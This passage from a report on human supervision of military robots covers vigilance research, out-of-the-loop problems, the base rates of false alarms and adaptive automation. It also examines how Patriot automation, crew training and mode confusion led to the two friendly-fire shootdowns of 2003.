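A simple display would help a pilot who has two seconds to look at it, but if it shows only "target confirmed", she can't see that the identification is based on one poor image. In the experiments on transparency, people were better at rejecting bad plans when they could see the software's reasons and uncertainty. Designers will have to decide which of these details to show immediately and which to show only when the pilot asks. Designers could test that choice by planting wrong identifications in simulators before anyone flies with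 eight drones.

### Everyone a robot needs

Fan-out counts only the person giving the orders. In the DARPA exercise, other people monitored safety in the field, maintained the vehicles, swapped batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and ran the software that passed orders to the swarm. Someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones that the simulated enemy had knocked out. A team member told the commander which plans and tasks to start. The two commanders took turns, and one reported being physically tired near the end of shifts longer than three hours. Adams and colleagues describe these jobs but do not say how many people did them, so the exercise provides no ratio of people to robots.

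Armies at war are much further from one person per hundred robots. Most ground robots in Ukraine are still remote-controlled, so each moving machine needs at least one operator. Ukraine's monthly mission counts do not show how many people each mission took, or whether the robots reduced the number of soldiers a brigade needed. People also have to work between missions. Near Kupiansk, a robot lasts only three or four trips before somebody has to prepare a replacement. Counts of drone crews should likewise include anyone who prepares the aircraft, fits its payload or guards the position.

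Civilian robot teams have a similar problem. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) note in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* that real missions typically give each robot its own operator or team, although research often assumes one person with many robots. They had eight pairs steer a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant. When sitting together, pairs finished in 293 seconds with a shared display and 385 seconds with separate displays. With a shared display, working apart instead of together increased the time to 352 seconds and workload from 38 to 58 out of 100. Where each robot still needs an operator, a shared display may help sooner than trying to give one person both machines. Sitting together also seems to help, but near the front one shell could hit both operators.

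To see how much supervision can save, imagine a unit with 20 robots that needs one support worker for every two of them, to charge, load and repair them:

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisors | Support workers | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Going from one robot per person to five saves 16 people, but going from five to ten saves only two more, and those two might be the people who had time to look at a doubtful picture. To reduce the number of soldiers further after reaching five robots each, the unit would do better to buy robots that need less charging and repair. Halving the support work would save five people without giving each supervisor more machines to watch.

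## Why attention fails when a machine usually works

A supervisor with too many robots misses errors because she has no time to look for them. With one or two reliable robots she has time, but she may still miss an error because she has watched for hours without seeing one.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, operators of British airborne radar kept missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, recount that the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why. He built a similarly monotonous test. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. People watched it for up to two hours and reported the skips. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man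 Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, no more than 1 movement in 100 was a skip.

Detection fell steeply around the first half-hour and then stayed low. Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also tried several variations, which Shalev describes:

| Variation | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| A 30-minute break after the first 30 minutes | Full recovery |
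| Waiting for a phone call, which came after an hour and urged people to try harder | Worse overall, but a sharp rise when the call came |
| A second display of an aircraft entering a "danger zone", with a warning to expect more signals there | None |

Reviewers disagree about why the phone call helped. Shalev calls the message motivating, while Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the improvement to the interruption. They report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

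### What declines during a watch

Suppose the squad leader watches a drone's video of a back gate for two hours, and a man crawls past near the end. She might look straight at him and see a bush, although she would have recognised him at the start. She might suspect a man but now want to be surer before she reports it. Or she might be thinking about home. In signal detection theory, the first is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. The third is a lapse of attention.

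Researchers have argued about these possibilities since the 1960s. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1977 review in which people's criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell in only some experiments, by about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Klein and Feltmate say that result is open to doubt because people in these experiments raise very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Someone who stops looking also makes fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, which in the data resembles a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity.

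Newer evidence mostly suggests that reduced sensitivity is not the problem. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, one study with finer measures found all three problems, but later studies found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment that also found no change in sensitivity. If this is right, a sharper picture will do little to help the squad leader in her second hour. She needs a reason to keep looking and to know that her platoon leader would like to hear about doubtful shapes.

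### Exhausted or bored

Researchers have two main explanations for the decrement, and they suggest opposite remedies. According to the overload explanation, watching uses up a limited mental capacity that cannot recover until the watch ends. Hemmerich and colleagues report that harder tasks have produced steeper declines, and that sleep loss makes this worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to hold locations in memory. People also find long watches tiring and stressful, which low arousal alone does not easily explain, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

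According to the underload account, attention fails because the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse at an undemanding task than at two tasks together, and reported more stray thoughts as time passed. More varied or engaging tasks improved performance.

Both accounts could be right at different levels of demand. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, although researchers have not always replicated this result. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) found that mild electrical brain stimulation reduced the decline only when the task was demanding, which also suggests that the decline has more than one cause.

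The newest research gives motivation a larger role. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced mind wandering, the use of other media and the decline in performance. They conclude that no single theory explains the decrement. But motivation is a limited remedy. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards have improved performance only briefly, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled with Mackworth's clock.

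Soldiers have far more at stake than volunteers watching a pointer, so the decrement might be partly a product of the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued this, saying that the decrement appears because people are made to keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also become worse at noticing critical events over time, and that similar declines occur in surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, in which sensitivity did not fall with time. The decline may therefore be smaller in the field than in the laboratory, but it is unlikely to be zero, because soldiers watching a screen at night have usually been assigned the task rather than chosen it.

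### Out of the loop

Even an alert supervisor can be slow to take over, because watching a task teaches her less about its current state than doing it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. A squad leader who steers a robot through a building knows which corridor is narrow and which door has jammed, but if she only watches, she has to work this out after the robot gets stuck.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts, to automate a navigation task. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, which was associated with lower situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from processing information actively to receiving it passively. If so, telling people to pay attention may not be enough,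 because someone can watch carefully without thinking through the next decision.

Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars need about 15 seconds to take back control, and as many as 40 before the car is fully steady. If a robot's supervisor took as long, a ground robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel about 22 metres in 15 seconds and 60 metres in 40. It could cross a street and enter the wrong building before the supervisor had proper control of it.

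Drivers can also choose to stop watching. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorated when they turned to other tasks. The evidence is less consistent for cars that automate only part of the driving, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload as mixed. A squad leader supervising a robot has less choice than these drivers about turning her attention elsewhere, because she must also lead her squad.

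### More automation and worse recovery

If watching is the problem, more automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails. Christopher Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, discuss the main evidence, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much they automated, then ranked them by how people performed. The figures below show how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

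| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

On average, more automation went with better routine work and worse recovery when the automation failed. But the method used only rankings, so it can't show how large the harm was. The experiments also varied widely. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment with 30 people, more automation went with better awareness and a heavier workload.

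The meta-analysis is best known for recommending that automation stop short of choosing actions. The harm to recovery seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, for example from marking a room "clear" to deciding that the squad should move on. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery, and the same three researchers conducted both. The recommendation makes sense, since a person who still chooses the action has to think about the situation, but there is little evidence for that exact boundary.

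In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning question whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of these four used military personnel, and neither fits the effect. In one, more automation went with worse routine performance, and in the other it made no difference to performance or awareness.

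Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They report that awareness rose with more automation and that handling of failures did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, while the software that guided the crews kept working. Working software would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. They also note that the awareness test covered which readings were important rather than their current values, that each arrangement of the experiment had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did rise with automation.

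The objection about the valve matters most for mixed teams, because a supervisor's hardest case is a robot that is itself wrong, and the nuclear experiment did not test this. Johnson (2025) describes the trade-off as clear, which is too confident given how few professionals researchers have tested. But the nuclear results give an army no reason to expect that trained soldiers will recover quickly from a robot's mistakes.

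### Alarms that are usually false

An alarm seems a good answer to all this, because it lets the supervisor look away until something goes wrong. The difficulty is that faults are rare. Suppose software checks a robot for faults, and 1 check in 1,000 coincides with a real one. The alarm catches 95% of the faults and goes off by mistake in only 2% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
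|---|---|---|
| Fault (100 checks) | 95 | 5 |
| No fault (99,900 checks) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The alarm sounds 2,093 times, and 95 of these are real, or about 1 in 22. If the squad leader spends 30 seconds on each alarm, she spends more than ten minutes on false ones for every fault she finds. There is about a 40% chance that her first 20 alarms are all false. If they are, she has never seen the alarm be right, and she may begin to put off checking it until she finishes what she is doing, or stop checking. If she ignores half of the alarms, she will find only about 48 of the 100 faults, even though the device detects 95.

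Experiments on watchkeeping support this indirectly. In one that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at rows of disks and reported any row with a larger disk. The share of such rows varied from 2% to 36%. When they were rarer, people reported a smaller proportion of them and made fewer false reports. In the example, about 4.5% of alarms are real, which is near the bottom of the experiment's range.

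Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every fault, only 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% of checks would make about 1 alarm in 3 real. Sounding the alarm only when two different sensors agree can also help. If each is as accurate as the original and they err independently, about 2 alarms in 3 are real, and the pair still catches 90 of the 100 faults. But the second sensor adds little when smoke or jamming makes both err at once.

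When this alarm stays quiet, a fault is present in only about 1 check in 20,000, so the squad leader has almost no reason to search for the five faults it misses. An enemy who learns which faults the alarm can't detect will try to cause them.

### Danger, heat and lost sleep

People watch best at a moderate level of arousal, according to several accounts that Hemmerich and colleagues review. They disengage when arousal is too low and become active but unfocused when it is too high. In urgent or emotional situations, a striking event can trigger an action that conflicts with what the person meant to do. Gunfire would therefore make a bored supervisor more alert, but it might also draw her eyes to the front of the building just as a robot at the back reports movement.

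Sleep loss makes the vigilance decrement worse. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is greater when the task is more demanding. British experiments from around 1960 found instead that one night without sleep harmed performance mainly in long, dull tests, and that a complex or exciting task could remove the effect. There was some evidence that heat differs in this respect, so an absorbing task may not protect a soldier who is hot. Because the findings on sleep loss conflict, a commander cannot safely assume that combat will keep tired supervisors alert.

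Night shifts also make it harder to stay attentive, because alertness follows the body clock. People who are naturally most alert in the evening suffer most from working at the wrong time. Posture also has some effect. In work that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, people who stood for a long time responded more slowly to keep the same accuracy, and lying down was associated with more mind wandering. A soldier supervising a robot from a trench may have to stand for a long time or lie down.

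Waking someone to take over is risky too. When researchers woke sailors at night and tested them within 15 minutes, the sailors did much worse on tests of reaction time, arithmetic and steadiness than they did by day. An army that wakes a relief supervisor should give her time to wake up fully before she takes over, unless the first supervisor is in an even worse state. Long watches with little to do, like those the Patriot crews kept in 2003, combine several of these problems.

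Soldiers can check for tiredness before a watch with the psychomotor vigilance task. They press a button as soon as a timer starts, and responses slower than half a second count as lapses. Klein and Feltmate report that versions as short as three minutes have detected both partial and total sleep loss, and that practice hardly changes the scores. A platoon could use the task to choose between two possible supervisors, although a soldier who scores well at midnight may be inattentive by two.

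### Shorter watches and more to do

Rest is the best-supported remedy. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and much shorter breaks also help. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. These breaks take up about 9% of the watch. If the robots can safely stop for half a minute, one person can take these breaks without a replacement.

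If two soldiers alternate half-hour watches through an eight-hour night, they hand over 15 times and neither gets a decent sleep. At each handover, the new supervisor has to learn what the robots are doing, which markings are doubtful and what the last supervisor has already checked. Longer turns with short pauses are probably better for a small unit.

Giving a supervisor more to do helps only if the extra work suits the monitoring task. Mackworth's volunteers did worse while waiting for a phone call, and the second display did not help them. Leaving the supervisor part of the main task seems safer, since the loss of awareness in Endsley and Kiris's experiment depended on how much control people kept. For instance, the squad leader might choose the order in which the robots search the rooms, so that she has to keep the floor plan in mind. She should be able to hand this job back during a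 firefight.

### Planted faults

Planting artificial errors among the real ones should counter a supervisor's tendency to require more evidence before reporting an error, because people report errors more readily when there are more to find. It also lets the software tell her immediately whether she was right, and feedback reduced the decline in detection over time in Mackworth's experiments.

Planting errors to test her attention could have serious side effects. Suppose a robot makes 5 wrong markings in 1,000 and the software plants 45 more. Nine in ten errors are then tests, and she may come to treat every error as one, much as she learned to ignore the alarm. She may also overrule more correct markings. And if a soldier acts on a planted "clear" before the software reveals it, he could be killed. In combat, the software should plant errors only in recorded pictures that nobody is using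 to make decisions, and reveal each one immediately. Planting errors in live markings is safer in training exercises.

### Automation that adapts, and sensors that watch the supervisor

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does depending on the person's state. When the squad leader is overloaded, it might take over the drones' routes, and when she has too little to do, it might give some of the work back. This follows from the evidence that both extremes harm attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns, however, that automation can harm overall performance if it fails to reduce workload or merely changes its form. Switching can also cause problems. If the software takes over the drones in a busy moment and returns them two minutes later, she won't know what they have done in the meantime, and may need the same 15 to 40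 seconds that drivers need to regain control. She should at least see each change and be able to refuse it.

For ground robots, this is still mostly research. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a remotely controlled robot should take account of its operator's attention, workload and tolerance of risk when it judges whether ground is passable. The survey concludes that current models do not fully capture this joint judgement.

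Adaptation also requires a way to tell when attention is failing. A timer is too crude because the familiar curve of decline is an average, which Hemmerich and colleagues report that individuals seldom follow. Response times are more promising. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people detected signals best when they were also responding quickly to a light. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise new work in which patterns in response times helped predict lapses, and another study in which brain recordings distinguished attention from mind wandering. A supervisor who regularly answers a robot's questions already produces response times, so using them requires no extra equipment, but this method fails on a quiet watch, when she has nothing to answer.

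Body sensors don't require the supervisor to respond, but their signals are harder to interpret. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies them to air traffic control, which resembles robot supervision more than Mackworth's clock does, and uses the psychomotor vigilance task as the standard for comparison. Air traffic controllers work indoors and sit fairly still. The wristbands in the Wingman study, by contrast, could barely show whether a cadet was shooting. Eye trackers can detect when a supervisor has closed her eyes or looked away for a minute, but they may miss a wandering mind if she is still looking at the screen.

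Like the alarm, any such sensor can give more false warnings than correct ones, because lapses are rare. Suppose a supervisor's attention lapses in 24 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and a sensor detects 80% of those minutes but wrongly reports a lapse in 10% of the others. It gives about 65 warnings, of which 19 are correct. If each warning buzzes her wrist, the device will interrupt her about 46 times while she is paying attention, and she will soon take it off. The same sensor could be useful if it did something less disruptive, such as making the robots wait a few seconds longer for her to check a doubtful room.

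## The skills a supervisor needs and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A supervisor who stays alert can still fail if she does not know what her machine will do next or when it is likely to be wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews supervising Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, suspected a lack of vigilance and asked how to keep crews ready through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, investigated for him. Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier about the weapon's design and how the Army trained and assigned its crews.

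### Approving a shot or stopping one

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats but cannot fire until a soldier approves, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it, so the crew is on the loop. Soldiers can also abort a missile in flight.

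Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification is more likely. The automatic mode was also mostly "all-or-none": once a crew had switched it on, they had few ways to influence its decisions short of stopping it.

Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found the computer's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, because they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to direct each step. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

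### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and their missile killed both men on board the Tornado instantly.

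The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew also lacked other ways to identify the aircraft. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used either. McCarthy points out in an MIT thesis on the accident that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

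The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The ministry says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the aircraft in a minute, but not in ten seconds. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

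### An F-18 and an order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This put a person back in the loop, but the order that released the missile was an order to make a launcher ready, not an explicit order to fire.

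In April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the launchers prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot what it meant in the rush. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to look for the target. The ballistic missile did not exist, and the Patriot instead hit an F-18, killing the pilot.

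According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command instead blamed operators at two batteries and a command centre, who all mistook the F-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft at all. If he is right, saving the pilot would have required someone to question whether the track was real or to know what "ready" would do, and more skill at telling jets from missiles would not have helped.

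An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Where the errors came from

| | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error | Broad criteria matched a descending jet; the jet's IFF did not answer | Interference created a false missile track |
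| Mode confusion | None reported | "Ready" meant "prepare" to the director and "fire" to the system |
| Training | Crews learned to react fast and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Crews had learned the same trust |
| Command decisions | The battery operated without its communications equipment, under loose self-defence rules | Commanders kept automatic mode and relied on standby as a brake |

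Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. That description fits the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire, better than the F-18 shootdown. If so, each of the two modes failed once, and requiring a soldier's approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown. The soldier who approved the shot had only the computer's symbol and the lack of an IFF reply to go on, so approval added little independent judgement.

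The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which the coalition made about 41,000 flights. Patriot also fired on two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 targets were friendly. Measured against all coalition flights, those two errors are a rate of only about one in 20,000. A crew that judged the system by all the aircraft it had correctly left alone would therefore trust it far too much when it proposed to fire.

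The same problem weakens IFF as evidence. The board found that the encrypted version of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Even if only 1% of friendly flights had failed to answer a query, that would have been 410 flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles. An aircraft's failure to answer was therefore a poor reason to shoot without checking further.

### Drills, short courses and crews that moved on

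Testers had seen Patriot misclassify targets in a series of trials before the war. According to Hawley's 2007 report, developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that soldiers would make up for the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. The crews absorbed a culture of "trusting the system without question".

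The crews' training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills". A crew practised a known sequence until they could do it quickly and correctly, much as they practised setting up the launchers. The board considered Patriot too deadly a weapon for soldiers who had only passed Table VIII, a limited certification for new crews. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that people with experience of Patriot call this certification a "learners permit". Passing Table VIII showed that a crew could handle situations in which things were what they appeared to be.

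After the 1991 war, the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. Its normal career system then moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert. A later Army-sponsored study interviewed 15 Patriot operators who had 2.9 years of experience on average. To reach 5,000 hours in that time, a soldier would have to practise about 33 hours every week, on top of guard duty, maintenance and other duties. Norman's figure is a rule of thumb that was not derived from Patriot, and other researchers put it at 10,000 hours. But even if the true number were half of Norman's, many crews would struggle to reach it before their next posting.

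Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. An officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That is impressive, though a general warning that people will overtrust a machine is easier to confirm than a forecast of when they will do so. Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not how many they will make or when.

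The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017, Hawley thought training was still too short and crews still moved on too soon. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 kept appearing, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Why more automation can demand more skill

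Hawley argues that a soldier often needs more skill when a computer does more of the work. The computer takes over the routine cases and leaves the soldier those it handles badly. To notice such a case, she has to know how the software reaches its decisions and what could cause it to make mistakes, as well as how to do the job herself. In effect, the Army brings in automation because it expects the computer to do better than a person, but still relies on a person to recognize when the computer is wrong.

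Hawley concludes that an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew will rarely know when to use any veto they have.

Supervisors also lose skills they no longer use. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Automated protections had made stalls rare, and some analysts worried that the protections had also made pilots less able to cope without them. The crew also faced many confusing warnings, so lost skill does not fully explain the crash.

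A squad leader could lose skill in the same way. If her robots always choose the route, she may become worse at judging terrain and no longer be able to tell when a robot has chosen badly. Planning some routes by hand in training would maintain that skill. She would need separate practice to learn how the robots' route software goes wrong.

Simulators can help with both, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are the hardest to reproduce. Crews also do not always get realistic practice at waiting. Patriot soldiers on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, but training at home seldom includes long periods of watching.

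### When a machine should fire by itself

Hawley is not against automatic fire. If an enemy launches many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that approves every shot itself may be overwhelmed. Suppose 12 missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs ten seconds to judge each one. The crew can deal with only six, and the other six get through, so distrusting the machine could kill more people than trusting it.

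After the F-18 was lost, the US military overcorrected. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits, so the decision, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but judged it a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control. One possible compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. The F-18 shootdown shows the weakness of this approach, because the batteries were in a mode meant for ballistic missiles and the computer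 had falsely detected one. Limiting automatic fire to one type of target protects other aircraft only if the machine can recognise that type reliably.

Limits on when and where the system may fire automatically would depend less on the computer's classification. Commanders could allow automatic fire only during a confirmed mass attack, keep friendly aircraft out of the area, and name the person who must switch it off afterwards.

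### Skills that Patriot crews need

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. From these interviews and earlier research they identified six skills:

- operating the system, which includes understanding why it behaves as it does
- maintaining situation awareness
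- interpreting what the displays and other units report
- making decisions
- staying vigilant
- managing the crew, for example by sharing out work and checking on each other

The soldiers also ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. This table gives the average scores, with 8 as the most harmful:

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
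| Failing to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixating on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

Automation bias came second to last, although investigators had treated it as a main cause of the shootdowns. Most soldiers said that the Army had stressed its dangers so much that they would not accept the computer's advice without question. They may be right, but people who overtrust a machine have difficulty noticing that they do. The warrant officers who specialise in the system rated the problem as more serious than others did, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that automation bias often comes from a lack of knowledge.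 For instance, an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to question what it shows.

That would explain why the soldiers ranked understanding the system first. It also suggests that telling supervisors to be sceptical will achieve little unless they learn where the machine makes mistakes.

Soldiers reported teaching themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment. An army that relies on self-teaching will get a few experts and many people who know only the procedures.

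### Training with difficult cases

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes two stages of training. Crews first master normal operations, then face cases in which the computer is wrong, the information conflicts or a link has failed. Part of the reasoning comes from research on how experts decide under time pressure. They recognise a pattern they have met before and recall what worked, and seldom list and compare options. A crew that has met only normal patterns will therefore tend to see a normal pattern in a strange situation.

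Training needs more than a simulation of the 2003 events, because the next failure will probably look different. Hawley and Mares also estimate that trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start playing to beat it, which makes it less useful for training. After each exercise, an instructor who knows the job well should explain why each decision was good or bad, since a crew can shoot down the right target for the wrong reason.

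A drill might teach the squad leader to send soldiers in when the robot marks a room clear. In a difficult case, the robot marks the room clear from the doorway while a drone's heat camera shows a warm patch by the far wall. In the next case, a radiator might cause the same warm patch, so that she doesn't learn to overrule the robot whenever two sensors disagree.

Published results from trials of such training are hard to find. Drzymala and colleagues made seven recommendations based on interviews, including teaching soldiers why the system does things and scoring supervision skills separately from whether a crew hit the right target. In a 2007 report, Hawley mentions a demonstration of new training methods for air-defence units, which he calls only "a tentative first step".

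In the best-documented test, a Patriot unit tried out software written to fix many of the problems of 2003. While preparing in 2005 and 2006, the unit completed the scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the intended level of performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Because the software and command arrangement were also new, the test cannot show how much better a well-trained crew would have done.

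### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships and can also fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these similar machines:

| | Army Patriot, up to 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred approach | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Two soldiers in a van at each battery, linked to battalion headquarters | Several qualified sailors, even in an automatic mode |
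| Switching on automation | Mostly all or nothing | Separate settings for querying IFF, identifying tracks, removing false ones and firing |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system | Expect that parts such as IFF may fail |

Aegis's separate settings let a crew automate the tedious work without giving up the decision to fire. The extra people can also check each other, if they look at the evidence independently. In the 2006 test, the Army tried to copy part of this by adding a command post modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser. It had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough.

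The evidence that the Navy's way is safer is weak. The services face different threats, and nobody can compare their error rates without knowing how often each crew had a chance to make a mistake. An Aegis ship, the Vincennes, was responsible for a far deadlier error than either Patriot shootdown. The Navy then spent more than ten years on research and concluded that crews needed deep technical knowledge, practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and training as a team. Hawley's recommendations for the Army are similar.

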